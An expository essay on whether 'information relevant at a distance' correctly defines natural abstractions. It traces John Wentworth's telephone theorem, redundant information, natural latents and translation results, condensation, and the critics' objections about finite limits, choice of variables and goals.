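# Is "information relevant at a distance" the right definition of natural abstraction?

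## The hypothesis and its first definition, information relevant at a distance

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has compact high-level summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, the rotation of a gear or the category "tree", and that many different kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same ones. These shared summaries are the natural abstractions. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), has developed the idea since about 2020, mostly in posts on the web forum LessWrong. He cares about it because people want things that involve trees, cars and other people, and never think about the particles underneath. He argues that specifying what people want is much easier if a machine has the same concepts.

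In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) split the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For example, a resistor contains a vast number of moving molecules, but the rest of the circuit responds only to the relation between its voltage and current. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical and hoped to prove much of the third with theorems.

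The wording of abstractability includes a definition ("relevant far away"), which makes it easy to confuse two separate claims. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner distinguished them in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). The universality claim is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, however we define abstractions. The definitional claim is that a particular formula describes those abstractions correctly. Chan and his co-authors had in mind Wentworth's later formula, which uses redundant information, but the distinction is just as useful for the definition based on distance. Universality could hold even if the formula is wrong. If every image-recognition network had an internal detector for trees, that would be good evidence for universality, but almost no evidence that "tree" is the information about a tree that is relevant far away.

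A correct formula should return the familiar answers in familiar cases, such as temperature for a gas or rotation for a gear. It should leave out junk, such as the thermal motion of one particular atom in the gear, or an arbitrary mixture like three parts rotational speed to two parts temperature. It shouldn't depend on one agent's aims or senses, since other agents would then have little reason to arrive at the same summaries. People must also be able to check it. Wentworth imagined an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in an environment and outputs its abstractions in a standard format, so that people can see whether they recognise them.

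### The ingredients of the definition

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is an exact report of it, I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If Y is a separate toss, I(X;Y) is 0. If Y is a report that is wrong one time in ten, I(X;Y) is about 0.53 bits.

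A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps all the information relevant to a given question. Suppose someone has a thousand measurements from a bell curve and wants to estimate its centre and width. The sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are as useful for this as the full list, and two numbers would still be enough for a million measurements. Wentworth remarks in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) that the full data set is always a sufficient statistic too, just not a useful one. The interesting case is the minimal sufficient statistic, which discards as much as possible while remaining sufficient.

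A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the game of telephone, for example, players whisper a message down a line, and the tenth player hears only the ninth. Similarly, a Markov blanket is a boundary in a network of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Someone who knows the state of the boundary can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes at one time and opens later. The contents can affect the room only through the walls, or through the state the contents are in when the box is closed and when it is opened.

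The definition starts with an object inside a blanket, which is inside a larger blanket, and so on outwards. These layers form a Markov chain, because the object affects the tenth layer only through the ninth. The object's natural abstraction is the information about it that is still present in very distant layers. The layers can follow one another in space, like shells of air around a hot toaster, or in time, like successive snapshots of a box of gas. Distance means the number of intermediate steps. On Wentworth's view, starlight reaches the eye through a very long chain of steps, each of which happens to preserve nearly all the information, even though the light may seem to arrive in a single step.

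Starting from distance makes intuitive sense. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a mouse fleeing a cat doesn't need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because noise erases those details before they could affect the mouse in any way it could predict. Information about the cat's position and direction does reach the mouse, and it would reach most other creatures nearby, whatever they wanted.

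### The telephone theorem

Wentworth gave the definition its mathematical backing in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The theorem applies to any Markov chain X0, X1, X2 and so on, where X0 is the object and Xt is the layer t steps away. The mutual information I(X0;Xt) cannot rise as t grows, so it approaches a limit. Each Xt also has a summary that contains all its information about X0, and this summary converges to a fixed quantity. In his September 2021 project update, Wentworth wrote that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". Months earlier, he had found the key piece, a result on when two variables carry exactly the same information about a third, but had dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships.

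Wentworth published an argument in outline, and Chan and colleagues later supplied a formal statement and proof. The steps are these:

1. Passing a message on cannot add information about its origin. Since X0 influences the layer at t+1 only through the layer at t, the mutual information with X0 at step t+1 is at most what it was at step t. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
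2. Mutual information is never negative. A quantity that only falls, and cannot fall below zero, approaches a limit (provided it was finite to begin with).
3. Late in the chain, therefore, the total drop between a layer Xs and any later layer Xt is tiny. This drop equals I(X0;Xs|Xt), which is what Xs could still add about X0 for someone who already knows Xt.
4. If Xs can add almost nothing, then the forecast of X0 based on Xs, written P(X0|Xs), must nearly agree with the forecast based on Xt. The drop in step 3 is in fact exactly the average gap between the two forecasts, on a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence.
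5. So the forecasts settle down. The forecast P(X0|Xt) is also the minimal sufficient statistic of Xt for predicting X0, and this gives the summary that the theorem promises.

In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang proved that, for variables with finitely many values, no information about X0 is lost between neighbouring layers if and only if some function of one layer equals some function of the other with probability 1, and each function contains all the information its layer has about X0. Wentworth calls this equality between the functions a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the length of the message might satisfy such a constraint, if every player reliably preserves it.

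To illustrate the theorem, let each Xt hold two fair bits. At every step, the chain copies one bit exactly and flips the other with probability 0.1. At the start, the pair carries 2 bits of information about its initial value. The noisy bit's share falls to about 0.53 bits after one step, 0.08 after five, and 0.0001 after twenty, while the copied bit still carries 1, so the total falls towards 1. Someone who sees the layer at step twenty knows the copied bit's original value for certain, but has at best a 50.6% chance of guessing the noisy bit's correctly. The minimal summary still keeps the noisy bit at every finite step, because that chance never reaches exactly 50%, and drops it only in the limit.

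The same is true of many physical cases, and Wentworth calls this the theorem's "big loophole". He imagines someone who cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more pieces to match each copy, and so on. Every cut adds a random error with standard deviation σ. No layer of strings shares any exact quantity with the next, but the average length changes less and less from one layer to the next because the errors of more and more strings cancel. In the limit, the average gives the original length with an error of standard deviation σ, which counts as conserved information.

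In what they called an uncharitable summary, one reader replied to *The Telephone Theorem* that to predict X0 from Xt, it's enough to keep the forecast of X0 given Xt, which is true by definition, and that a chain cannot keep losing information forever. This is a fair account of the mathematics, but it omits how Wentworth wanted to use it. He hoped that people could search for conserved quantities by solving equations instead of computing enormous probability distributions. In a box of gas, energy, the number of molecules and the volume persist while chaos scrambles the rest, and physicists describe gases by these quantities or equivalents such as temperature and pressure. But that list came from existing physics. The theorem guarantees that a settled forecast exists but gives no method for turning it into something like "temperature". Even so, Wentworth (2023) wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem*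 that it remained his main foundation for the mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half.

### How far is far?

The theorem concerns an infinite limit, and nobody lives there. Add a third bit to the example, one that flips with probability only 0.001 per step:

| Steps from the start | Exactly copied bit | Bit that flips with probability 0.001 | Bit that flips with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
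| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.56 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

One bit of information about the starting value fades slowly and is still well worth knowing a hundred steps away. Another is almost gone after twenty steps. Neither counts for anything in the limit, so a definition based only on the limit does not distinguish between them.

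Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gear. Its rotational speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has wiped out that information at the distance of another galaxy, and the speed is certainly irrelevant at the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes the gear, which was one of the cases it had to cover. It would exclude trees and cats too. Most of the abstractions people care about seem to be relevant only at intermediate distances, and only a few conserved quantities would still be relevant at the largest ones.

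The obvious repair is to fix a distance and ask what information survives that far. But someone must choose the distance, and a bacterium, a mechanic and an astronomer would presumably choose differently, so the definition would depend on the agent, which it was supposed to avoid. The repair would work best if information disappeared in clear stages, with long stretches between them where hardly any was lost, because a whole range of distances would then give the same answer. Chan and his co-authors ask whether the world has such separate levels or changes smoothly from one to the next, and the theorem doesn't settle this. In his reply to them, Wentworth agreed with the objection entirely. He wrote that finite approximations were "clearly the right way to go" and that he had held off on formal detail because he didn't yet know how best to handle them.

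Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, was harsher. He shares the hope behind Wentworth's research, which he reviewed in the same month, March 2023. His example is a gas in which someone wants to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a very long time. A being that knew the starting state precisely enough and could simulate every collision would get the answer. Any other mind, human or superintelligent, can do no better than a statistical forecast based on the average energy. Soares would like to know how far "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect, and he did not find that Wentworth's theorems helped. He spent most of his effort on a later relative of the telephone theorem, about redundant information, which turned out to hold only for infinitely many variables. He objected that there are only finitely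 many windows. He made much the same objection to the telephone theorem, saying that it applies only in the infinite case and that what holds there isn't the limit of anything sensible one can say about finite cases.

This verdict on the telephone theorem is slightly too strong, because the theorem's proof does contain a finite statement. A chain that starts with 2 bits has only 2 bits to lose, so fewer than twenty of its steps can lose more than a tenth of a bit each, however long the chain is. Most steps in any long chain must therefore be nearly lossless. But small losses at each step can still add up to near-total loss over the whole chain. The slowly fading bit in the table never loses more than about 0.011 bits in a single step, yet it has almost vanished after a thousand steps. So the finite statement doesn't identify which information survives. Soares's complaint is still right in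 substance, and Wentworth later allowed that around the time of their discussions he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

### The size and content of the summary

According to abstractability, the summary should be much smaller than the system, but the telephone theorem doesn't limit the summary's size. A chain that repeatedly copies an entire hard disk without error satisfies the theorem, and the conserved quantity is the entire disk. Classical mechanics provides a similar example. A sealed box of gas evolves deterministically and reversibly, so its exact state tomorrow determines its exact state today, and the mutual information between the two never falls. Wentworth's gas example works because he includes a little quantum uncertainty, which chaos amplifies until only a handful of quantities are predictable. This noise makes the summary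 small, and the theorem takes the noise as given.

Wentworth once wrote that abstractability, including low-dimensional summaries, was "now basically proven", though he added that the dimension of the summary still needed work. Chan and colleagues objected that the dimension was the whole content of the claim. They agreed that the universe has small summaries at large distances but doubted that the theorems were evidence for this. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat "deterministic constraint" as more or less implying "low-dimensional", which on reflection he thought was arguably false in general. In a set of slides on the hypothesis, he makes a more cautious claim, presenting it as an empirical finding that people can pick chunks of the world whose summaries are low-dimensional.

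Soares found a related gap in another result that Wentworth had hoped to combine with the telephone theorem. By the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which Wentworth generalised, data that have a summary of fixed size, however much data comes in, must follow a distribution from the exponential family, a well-behaved group that includes the bell curve. This would make abstractions much easier to represent on a computer. Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes a small summary of the observations exists, which was the thing he wanted explained. The conserved information must be small, and someone who looks at one patch of a gear must also be able to summarise briefly what the patch reveals about that information. Wentworth accepted that he had been confusing these two requirements.

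The definition also admits quantities that people don't use as concepts, such as a mixture of rotational speed and temperature. The theorem does exclude the thermal motion of a single atom, which noise erases within a few layers. But if rotational speed and temperature both survive at a distance, so does every combination of them, and a formula that only counts information can't distinguish the pair people use from some other pair from which one could compute it. Chan and colleagues observe that the mathematics defines all the surviving information as a whole and doesn't specify how it divides into separate concepts. That is a serious omission in a theory of concepts, though one can see it as unfinished work. Distance might determine which information is available to form concepts, and some further principle might determine how to divide it.

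### Which way is "away"?

The information relevant far from a gear also depends on the direction. If we draw the nested blankets along the gearbox, from one gear to the next, the angle of rotation survives. If we draw them as shells in the surrounding air, it may be the temperature that survives. Each sequence of blankets gives its own chain with its own limit, and the theorem applies to each separately. Wentworth's project update lists this among the open questions, since there are very many possible sequences, and hence very many features relevant in different "directions", which it would be good to compress somehow. This matters for the universality claim because two minds on different sides of the gear would receive different summaries, and would have no particular reason to agree unless some common information lay behind all the summaries. Wentworth's candidate for that common information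 was redundant information, which he proposed in February 2022 and which can be defined without blankets.

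## From distance to redundancy and natural latents

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth proposed that good abstractions are highly redundant, meaning that people can learn and apply them in many places, regardless of how far apart those places are. For example, nearly any pencil will show that pencils have a graphite core inside a wooden case, and someone who learns this from one pencil can use it to predict the next. Similarly, each small patch of a gear reveals how fast the whole gear is turning, and that speed predicts the motion of every other patch.

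He made this precise with a procedure called resampling. A program starts with a value for every variable in a system. At each step it picks one variable at random and replaces its value with one drawn from the probability distribution for that variable given all the others. The redundant information is whatever can still be learned about the starting values from the current values after very many steps. If the program discards the state of one patch of the gear, the other patches still fix the speed of rotation, so the new state has to match it, but the information about how the atoms in that patch were jiggling is permanently lost.

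The smallest example is a coin toss and a written record of it, each redrawn in turn from the other. If the record is always right, every redraw restores the original result, which survives forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a one in ten chance of introducing an error, and as in the game of telephone, the errors accumulate. After a hundred redraws, practically no information about the original toss is left.

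### From redundancy back to distance

The new definition covers the old one, because everything relevant at a distance is a function of the redundant information. By the telephone theorem, information that gets through a very long sequence of nested layers must be computable from each late layer alone. If the program redraws a variable in one of these layers, the next layer still holds the information and the new value has to agree with it, so the information survives. It follows that far-apart parts of the system are independent given the redundant information.

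This solves the problem of direction. A single summary now contains both what survives along the gearbox and what survives through the surrounding air, so there is no need to choose a sequence of blankets. But redundant information isn't always relevant at a distance. If two neighbouring trees share some detail exactly and no other tree has it, redrawing one tree at a time preserves the detail, even if nothing far away depends on it.

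Infinity is still a problem, because in a finite system where every combination of values has some chance of occurring, however small, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. In Wentworth's example, many people measure a stick, and resampling alternately redraws the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. With 10,000 measurements, each with an error of about 1 mm, the estimated length drifts by roughly 0.14 mm in a hundred rounds and by 14 mm in a million. So the length is redundant only if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds does. Wentworth wrote that he dealt with such subtleties mainly by ignoring them, since he was aiming for "physics-level rigor", and that he expected the proofs to contain subtle errors. When Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the work in 2023, they found only a proof sketch. One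 reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* commented that the main theorem assumes a summary of everything conserved without showing that this summary is small.

### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had replaced the infinite limit with two conditions on a finite set of variables. The clearest version is in Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*. The observables X1, X2 and so on are the variables that make up the data. A latent, written Λ, is a further variable that a model uses to explain them. It is a natural latent if it satisfies both of these conditions:

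- **Mediation:** the observables are independent of one another given Λ, so P(X1,X2|Λ) = P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observable alone fixes the value of Λ, so H(Λ|X1) = 0 and H(Λ|X2) = 0.

Each condition also has an approximate version, with an error measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X1 and X2 still share once Λ is known, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one observable.

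Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium each contain enough molecules to estimate the temperature very precisely, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because chaos scrambles the details and the exact state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other beyond the temperature. The temperature is therefore a natural latent, to a very good approximation. Whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant but doesn't mediate, because even when that is known, measuring one chunk at 80°C still shows that the other is at 80°C and not 60°C. The complete state of the gas between the chunks mediates but isn't redundant, because neither chunk contains enough information to determine it.

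Error terms also help with the question of what distance counts as far. In the earlier chain, one bit is copied exactly, one flips with probability 0.001 per step, and one flips with probability 0.1. If the observables are the first layer and a layer twenty steps later, the copied bit and the slowly fading bit together form a natural latent with a redundancy error of 0.14 bits and almost no mediation error. At a thousand steps, the copied bit alone is natural to within about 0.01 bits. At a hundred steps, neither choice is good, because including the slow bit gives 0.44 bits of redundancy error and leaving it out gives 0.56 bits of mediation error. The definition still doesn't choose the distance, but unlike the telephone theorem, it distinguishes distances that have a clean summary from those that don't.

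### The translation theorem

The central result is that any mediator determines anything redundant. To prove the exact case with two observables, let Λ be a mediator, and let R be a quantity that one can compute from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. Given Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so the R computed from X1 is independent of the R computed from X2. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has a single possible value. So once Λ is known, R has only one possible value, which means Λ determines R. Intuitively, Λ accounts for everything X1 and X2 share, which includes R.

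In the approximate case, the uncertainty about R given Λ is at most the mediation error plus the redundancy errors for the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, nearly all from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Using 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Using the first batch's actual error of zero lowers the bound to 0.058, which is reasonably close to the true figure of about 0.04.

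A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest piece of redundant information. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with different latents, and that both latents mediate between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If hers is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose she can be sure. Bob could use X1 as his latent, since X1 trivially mediates between itself and X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. He could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

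The second half of the proof is easy because the guarantee has to cover every possible Bob, including one who has memorised half the data and has no useful concepts. Alice might have more freedom if it covered a narrower class of minds. The guarantee also runs in only one direction. If Alice thinks in temperatures and Bob tracks every molecule, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not vice versa. The theorem is therefore about translation, which is not enough to establish the universality claim. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds might converge because a system that must pass its predictions through a channel with limited capacity has reason to use the smallest mediator. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an intuition.

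### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists if and only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. In a table of their joint probabilities, with the values of X1 as rows and those of X2 as columns, the nonzero entries must form blocks that share no rows or columns. X1 and X2 must be independent within each block, and the natural latent is the block's label.

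*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects the conditions for a natural latent to two older measures from information theory. Gács and Körner's common information is the most information that one can compute from either variable alone, and Wyner's is the least that a latent must contain to make the variables independent. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal, and typically they aren't. They differ for any two variables with a joint bell curve, unless the variables are independent or perfectly correlated. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), one percent of noise is enough to make equal measures differ.

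The definition therefore relies on its approximate version, which is meaningful only if the errors are small. The proven error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The redundancy condition above is the deterministic version. The original required only that each observable alone give all the information about the latent that the observables give together. Latents that satisfy mediation and this weaker condition are called stochastic natural latents, and they can contain irrelevant noise. If the bias of a coin is a natural latent, then so is the bias together with the roll of an unrelated die, and two agents could each add a different die. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024),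 Wentworth and Lorell showed that assuming determinism from the start removes this problem and makes the proofs much shorter.

Requiring the latent to be deterministic excludes nothing important in the exact case. If a stochastic natural latent exists, the table must split into blocks, and the block label is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar holds approximately, offered a bounty for a proof, and published their own in August 2025. They claimed that a stochastic natural latent with error ε implies a deterministic one with error of roughly 9ε. Their first step was to redraw the latent using only one of the observables, which they believed they had shown would preserve redundancy.

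In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the error need not stay small when a latent is redrawn. The original argument relied on an approximation that fails when probabilities shrink along with the differences between them. In their first counterexample, the error grew more than tenfold, and they later found cases where the increase has no limit. Lorell repaired this step on 31 October in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so errors from successive steps can be added up, and each error of the redrawn latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors. But Lorell wasn't sure it was the right measure. One reader defended the Kullback–Leibler divergence because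 it measures how much worse prediction or compression gets when it uses the wrong distribution, which relates directly to what minds would want to minimise.

The full conjecture remained open until August 2026, when Lorell, after about a month of work with large language models, proved it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1771 times that of the best stochastic one. Others have since helped to lower the constant to 698 and then to 96, and an example shows that it can't be lower than about 1.95. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. A factor of 2 would guarantee an error of at most 0.02 bits.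 Numerical searches suggest that the best possible constant is near 2, but nobody has proved it.

None of this affected the translation theorem, which assumes deterministic redundancy and uses only the fact that mediators determine redundant information. But for a year, the claim that this assumption loses no generality lacked a valid proof. In the post introducing the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell had cited the August 2025 result as their reason for thinking the claim was true. They later added a note that the proof had failed.

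Two deterministic latents are always available: a copy of one observable, and a constant. The copy works well when the observables are almost identical, and the constant when they are almost independent. While trying to rescue the conjecture, Harwood and Gillen tested simple families of distributions numerically and found that the best deterministic latent was always close to one of these two. Neither is much of an abstraction, since the copy summarises nothing and the constant carries no information. The families lacked the block structure that makes temperature work as a latent, so the finding doesn't count against the gas example. But it does mean that proving a low-error latent exists is not enough to identify a concept. One must also check that the latent is much smaller than the observables and still explains most of what they share.

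### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, which no two real minds do. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that nearly the same predictions need not lead to nearly the same latents if one measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Alice and Bob disagree about whether a channel for sending a million random bits works. If it works, the output X2 equals the input X1, and the natural latent is the whole million-bit message. If it is broken, X1 and X2 are independent, and the natural latent is empty. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion, to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. The full message is natural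 for Alice and the empty latent is natural for Bob, each to within about a billionth of a bit.

The replies to this example show only that it is harmless. They don't supply a notion of "nearly the same predictions" under which translation is safe. One fair reply is that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree at all. Fifty bits is a lot of evidence, as much as fifty coin tosses in a row coming up heads, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves call the two distributions intuitively very different. Another is that a single look at the input and output would settle the matter, since a million matching bits would overwhelm Bob's doubts. Some readers even thought the result was desirable, because a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole field.

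Wentworth and Lorell have made some progress on this. In July 2024 they added a bound for one particular latent, built by redrawing each observable given the others, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. The next month, *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) showed that if a latent stays natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is natural for every distribution in the mixture. Alice's and Bob's latents fail this test. In the discussion of *Natural Latents* in 2025, one author acknowledged that they had not shown that the theorem holds when the agents agree only approximately, so for two minds that learned from different data, it describes an ideal case.

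### Condensation

Another limitation of natural latents appears in a forest of oaks and pines, where two oaks resemble each other more than an oak resembles a pine. A latent that mediates among all the trees must therefore include what is special to oaks, but this can't be learned from a pine, so the latent isn't redundant. The forest as a whole has no good natural latent, even though "tree" and "oak" both seem like natural abstractions.

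Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with this by allowing many latents. In his review *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski notes that its goals and methods resemble Wentworth's. Ordinary compression shortens a description but may scramble it, so that you have to unpack everything to answer a small question. Demski writes in *Condensation and Relevance* that condensation sorts the information into separate droplets, so that typical questions need only a few of them.

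A model can have one latent for each group of observables, and each latent contributes only to the observables in its group. One latent might contribute to all the trees, another only to the oaks, and another to a single oak. The latents that contribute to an observable must together reproduce it exactly. For any set of observables, we can add up the bits in every latent that contributes to at least one of them, counting only the information in each latent that isn't already in the latents for larger groups containing its group. This total can't be less than the entropy of the set. A condensation is perfect if the total equals the entropy for every set of observables.

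In March 2026, Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how the two theories are related. A perfect condensation requires any one observable in a group to determine that group's latent, which is the redundancy condition. It also requires a pattern of independence that generalises mediation. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation, with one latent for everything shared and one for what is left over in each observable, but this doubles the error. Conversely, one can take any set of observables in a condensation and bundle all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The bundle mediates, but it is only weakly redundant, meaning that recovering it may require all but one of the observables. It is an ordinary natural latent when the set has no smaller groups with shared information of their own.

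Natural latents and condensation differ in how much agreement they guarantee between separate minds. Two exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other completely. Two perfect condensations must agree on the latent for oaks combined with the latents for all the larger groups that include oaks, but their oak latents alone may differ. When the condensation is imperfect, information can also leak between neighbouring latents, and Eisenstat's main agreement theorem allows for this. Condensation therefore offers a hierarchy of concepts, but with a looser guarantee for each one.

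Condensation also partly divides the surviving information into concepts, which information at a distance did not do. If a gear's speed affects one group of observables and its temperature affects another, condensation puts them in separate latents. But if both affect exactly the same observables, it puts them in a single latent, and the theory gives no more reason to prefer speed and temperature over two arbitrary mixtures of them than Wentworth's first definition did.

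## Whether abstractions depend on chosen variables, goals, observers or computing power

Resampling, natural latents and condensation all start from a list of observables, and the translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob use the same list. In an example from Chan and colleagues, whether any abstraction exists depends on which list is chosen. Two particles lie on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If the observables are the two positions, each reveals the other's sign, so the sign is redundant information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the particles' separation, and that description contains no redundant information.

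Suppose a coin toss puts both particles near +10 or both near −10, and each position also has its own independent noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Either position alone is enough to identify the toss, and once the toss is known, the positions are independent. The toss is therefore a natural latent with practically no error. The same system can be described by the separation and the centre of mass, which can be computed from the two positions and vice versa. The toss cancels out of the separation, leaving only the difference between the two noise terms. Because the bell curves have equal width, this difference is independent of the average position. So the separation and the centre of mass share no information, and their only natural latent is a constant.

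Cruder changes to the variables also affect which information is redundant. Listing one particle's position twice makes every detail of that position redundant. Merging both particles into a single variable leaves no redundant information, because there is no second variable to share it.

Wentworth replied that the physical world already comes divided up. Influences travel through neighbouring regions, so the observables should be small patches of space and time. A variable that mixes the states of five distant patches makes no sense as a starting point, and an evolving creature's senses wouldn't measure one. People can still describe each patch in many ways, but relabelling a variable's values doesn't change how much information it shares with the others.

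Wentworth's critics were sceptical for two reasons. A physicist may well describe a large number of particles by their common centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and these variables mix all the particles together. Also, many local changes of variables, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a global one. The first objection seems weaker than the second, because Wentworth can treat the centre of mass as something a mind works out from the patches. Its usefulness then shows that it is a good summary, not that it is a good observable.

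Locality also doesn't specify how large the patches should be. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "dog" is redundant across larger chunks or pieces of DNA but not across atoms. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, perhaps no small chunk would reveal what the whole machine is doing. When a reader raised these cases, Wentworth said that he and Lorell were working on the problem. He would like a condition based on being able to recognise a dog from most random samples of, say, 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because a secret can be spread over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it while each one alone reveals nothing. This requires variables with an enormous number of possible values, so he hoped that limiting that number would make the condition work.

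### A conserved parity

Flipping two randomly chosen bits at a time in a row of 1,000 random bits never changes the row's parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), because the number of ones goes up by two, goes down by two or stays the same. After 5,000 such steps, practically nothing else about the original row survives. The original and final rows each determine the parity, and given the parity, they are independent. Parity is therefore a natural latent between the two rows, and it is exactly the information that remains relevant far away in time. But few people would call parity a natural concept, and even someone who has seen 999 of the bits in a row has only a 50% chance of guessing it.

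Commenters disagreed about a similar example under Wentworth's post *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* One said that parity fails both conditions for a natural latent, and another said that it plays the same role as energy in a gas. They were using different observables. If the observables are the individual bits of one row, parity isn't redundant and doesn't mediate between the bits. The first 999 bits normally give no information about the last one, but together with the parity they determine it, so learning the parity makes the bits dependent. In a gas, energy meets both conditions, as temperature does.

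Wentworth's *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* gives a good reason to reject quantities like parity: observers never know all the inputs. He considers a function that assigns a random yes or no to every possible string of a million bits. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the bits has, on average, less than a thousand-trillionth of a bit of information about the answer. Almost all functions are this sensitive. The majority function, which gives whichever value is more common, is much less so. If a tenth of 1,000 random bits are hidden, guessing the majority from the rest is right about 90% of the time. Wentworth argues that natural abstractions must also be insensitive to missing inputs, because different agents never have exactly the same data.

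This would exclude parity, but insensitivity also depends on the choice of variables. If we replace the last bit of each row with the parity of the whole row, we lose no information and can read the parity from a single bit. Locality rules out this description if the bits are separate objects in separate places, because the new variable depends on all of them. The example is therefore a stronger objection to information at a distance than to redundancy, because distance in time admits parity outright, while redundancy excludes it as long as the observables are local parts of the system at one moment.

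### Goals

An abstraction discards information, and what people can discard depends on what they want to know. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, therefore defines abstraction relative to a set of queries about the system. He starts with a short list of summaries and finds the probability distribution that agrees with them and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. The abstraction "leaks" to the extent that this distribution and the real system give different answers to the queries, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answers, averaged over the queries.

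Treating a plane as frictionless causes little error when predicting how fast a block slides down an icy slope, but a lot when predicting whether a block will stay put on a wooden one. Millidge writes, "The goodness of any abstraction is relative to the queries one makes of it." A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a post that restates natural latents in terms of program length, similarly called real-world categories partly value-laden, because agents care about some features more than others and this affects which categories are worth having. The reviewer thought rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to keep a chosen kind of error small, might capture part of this.

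The main reply is that noise destroys most information before it can matter to any distant goal, so all agents choose from the same small pool. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, challenged Wentworth with an agent that cares only about the position of one particular gas particle. Wentworth answered that earlier measurements predict this position no better than pressure, volume and temperature do, as with the velocity of Soares's particle 57. Of those three, only volume helps, since at equilibrium the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, whatever the pressure. The agent's strange goal therefore selects an item already in the pool rather than adding a new one. If the agent cares only about the tenth digit of the position, even the volume is useless, and the agent needs no abstractions.

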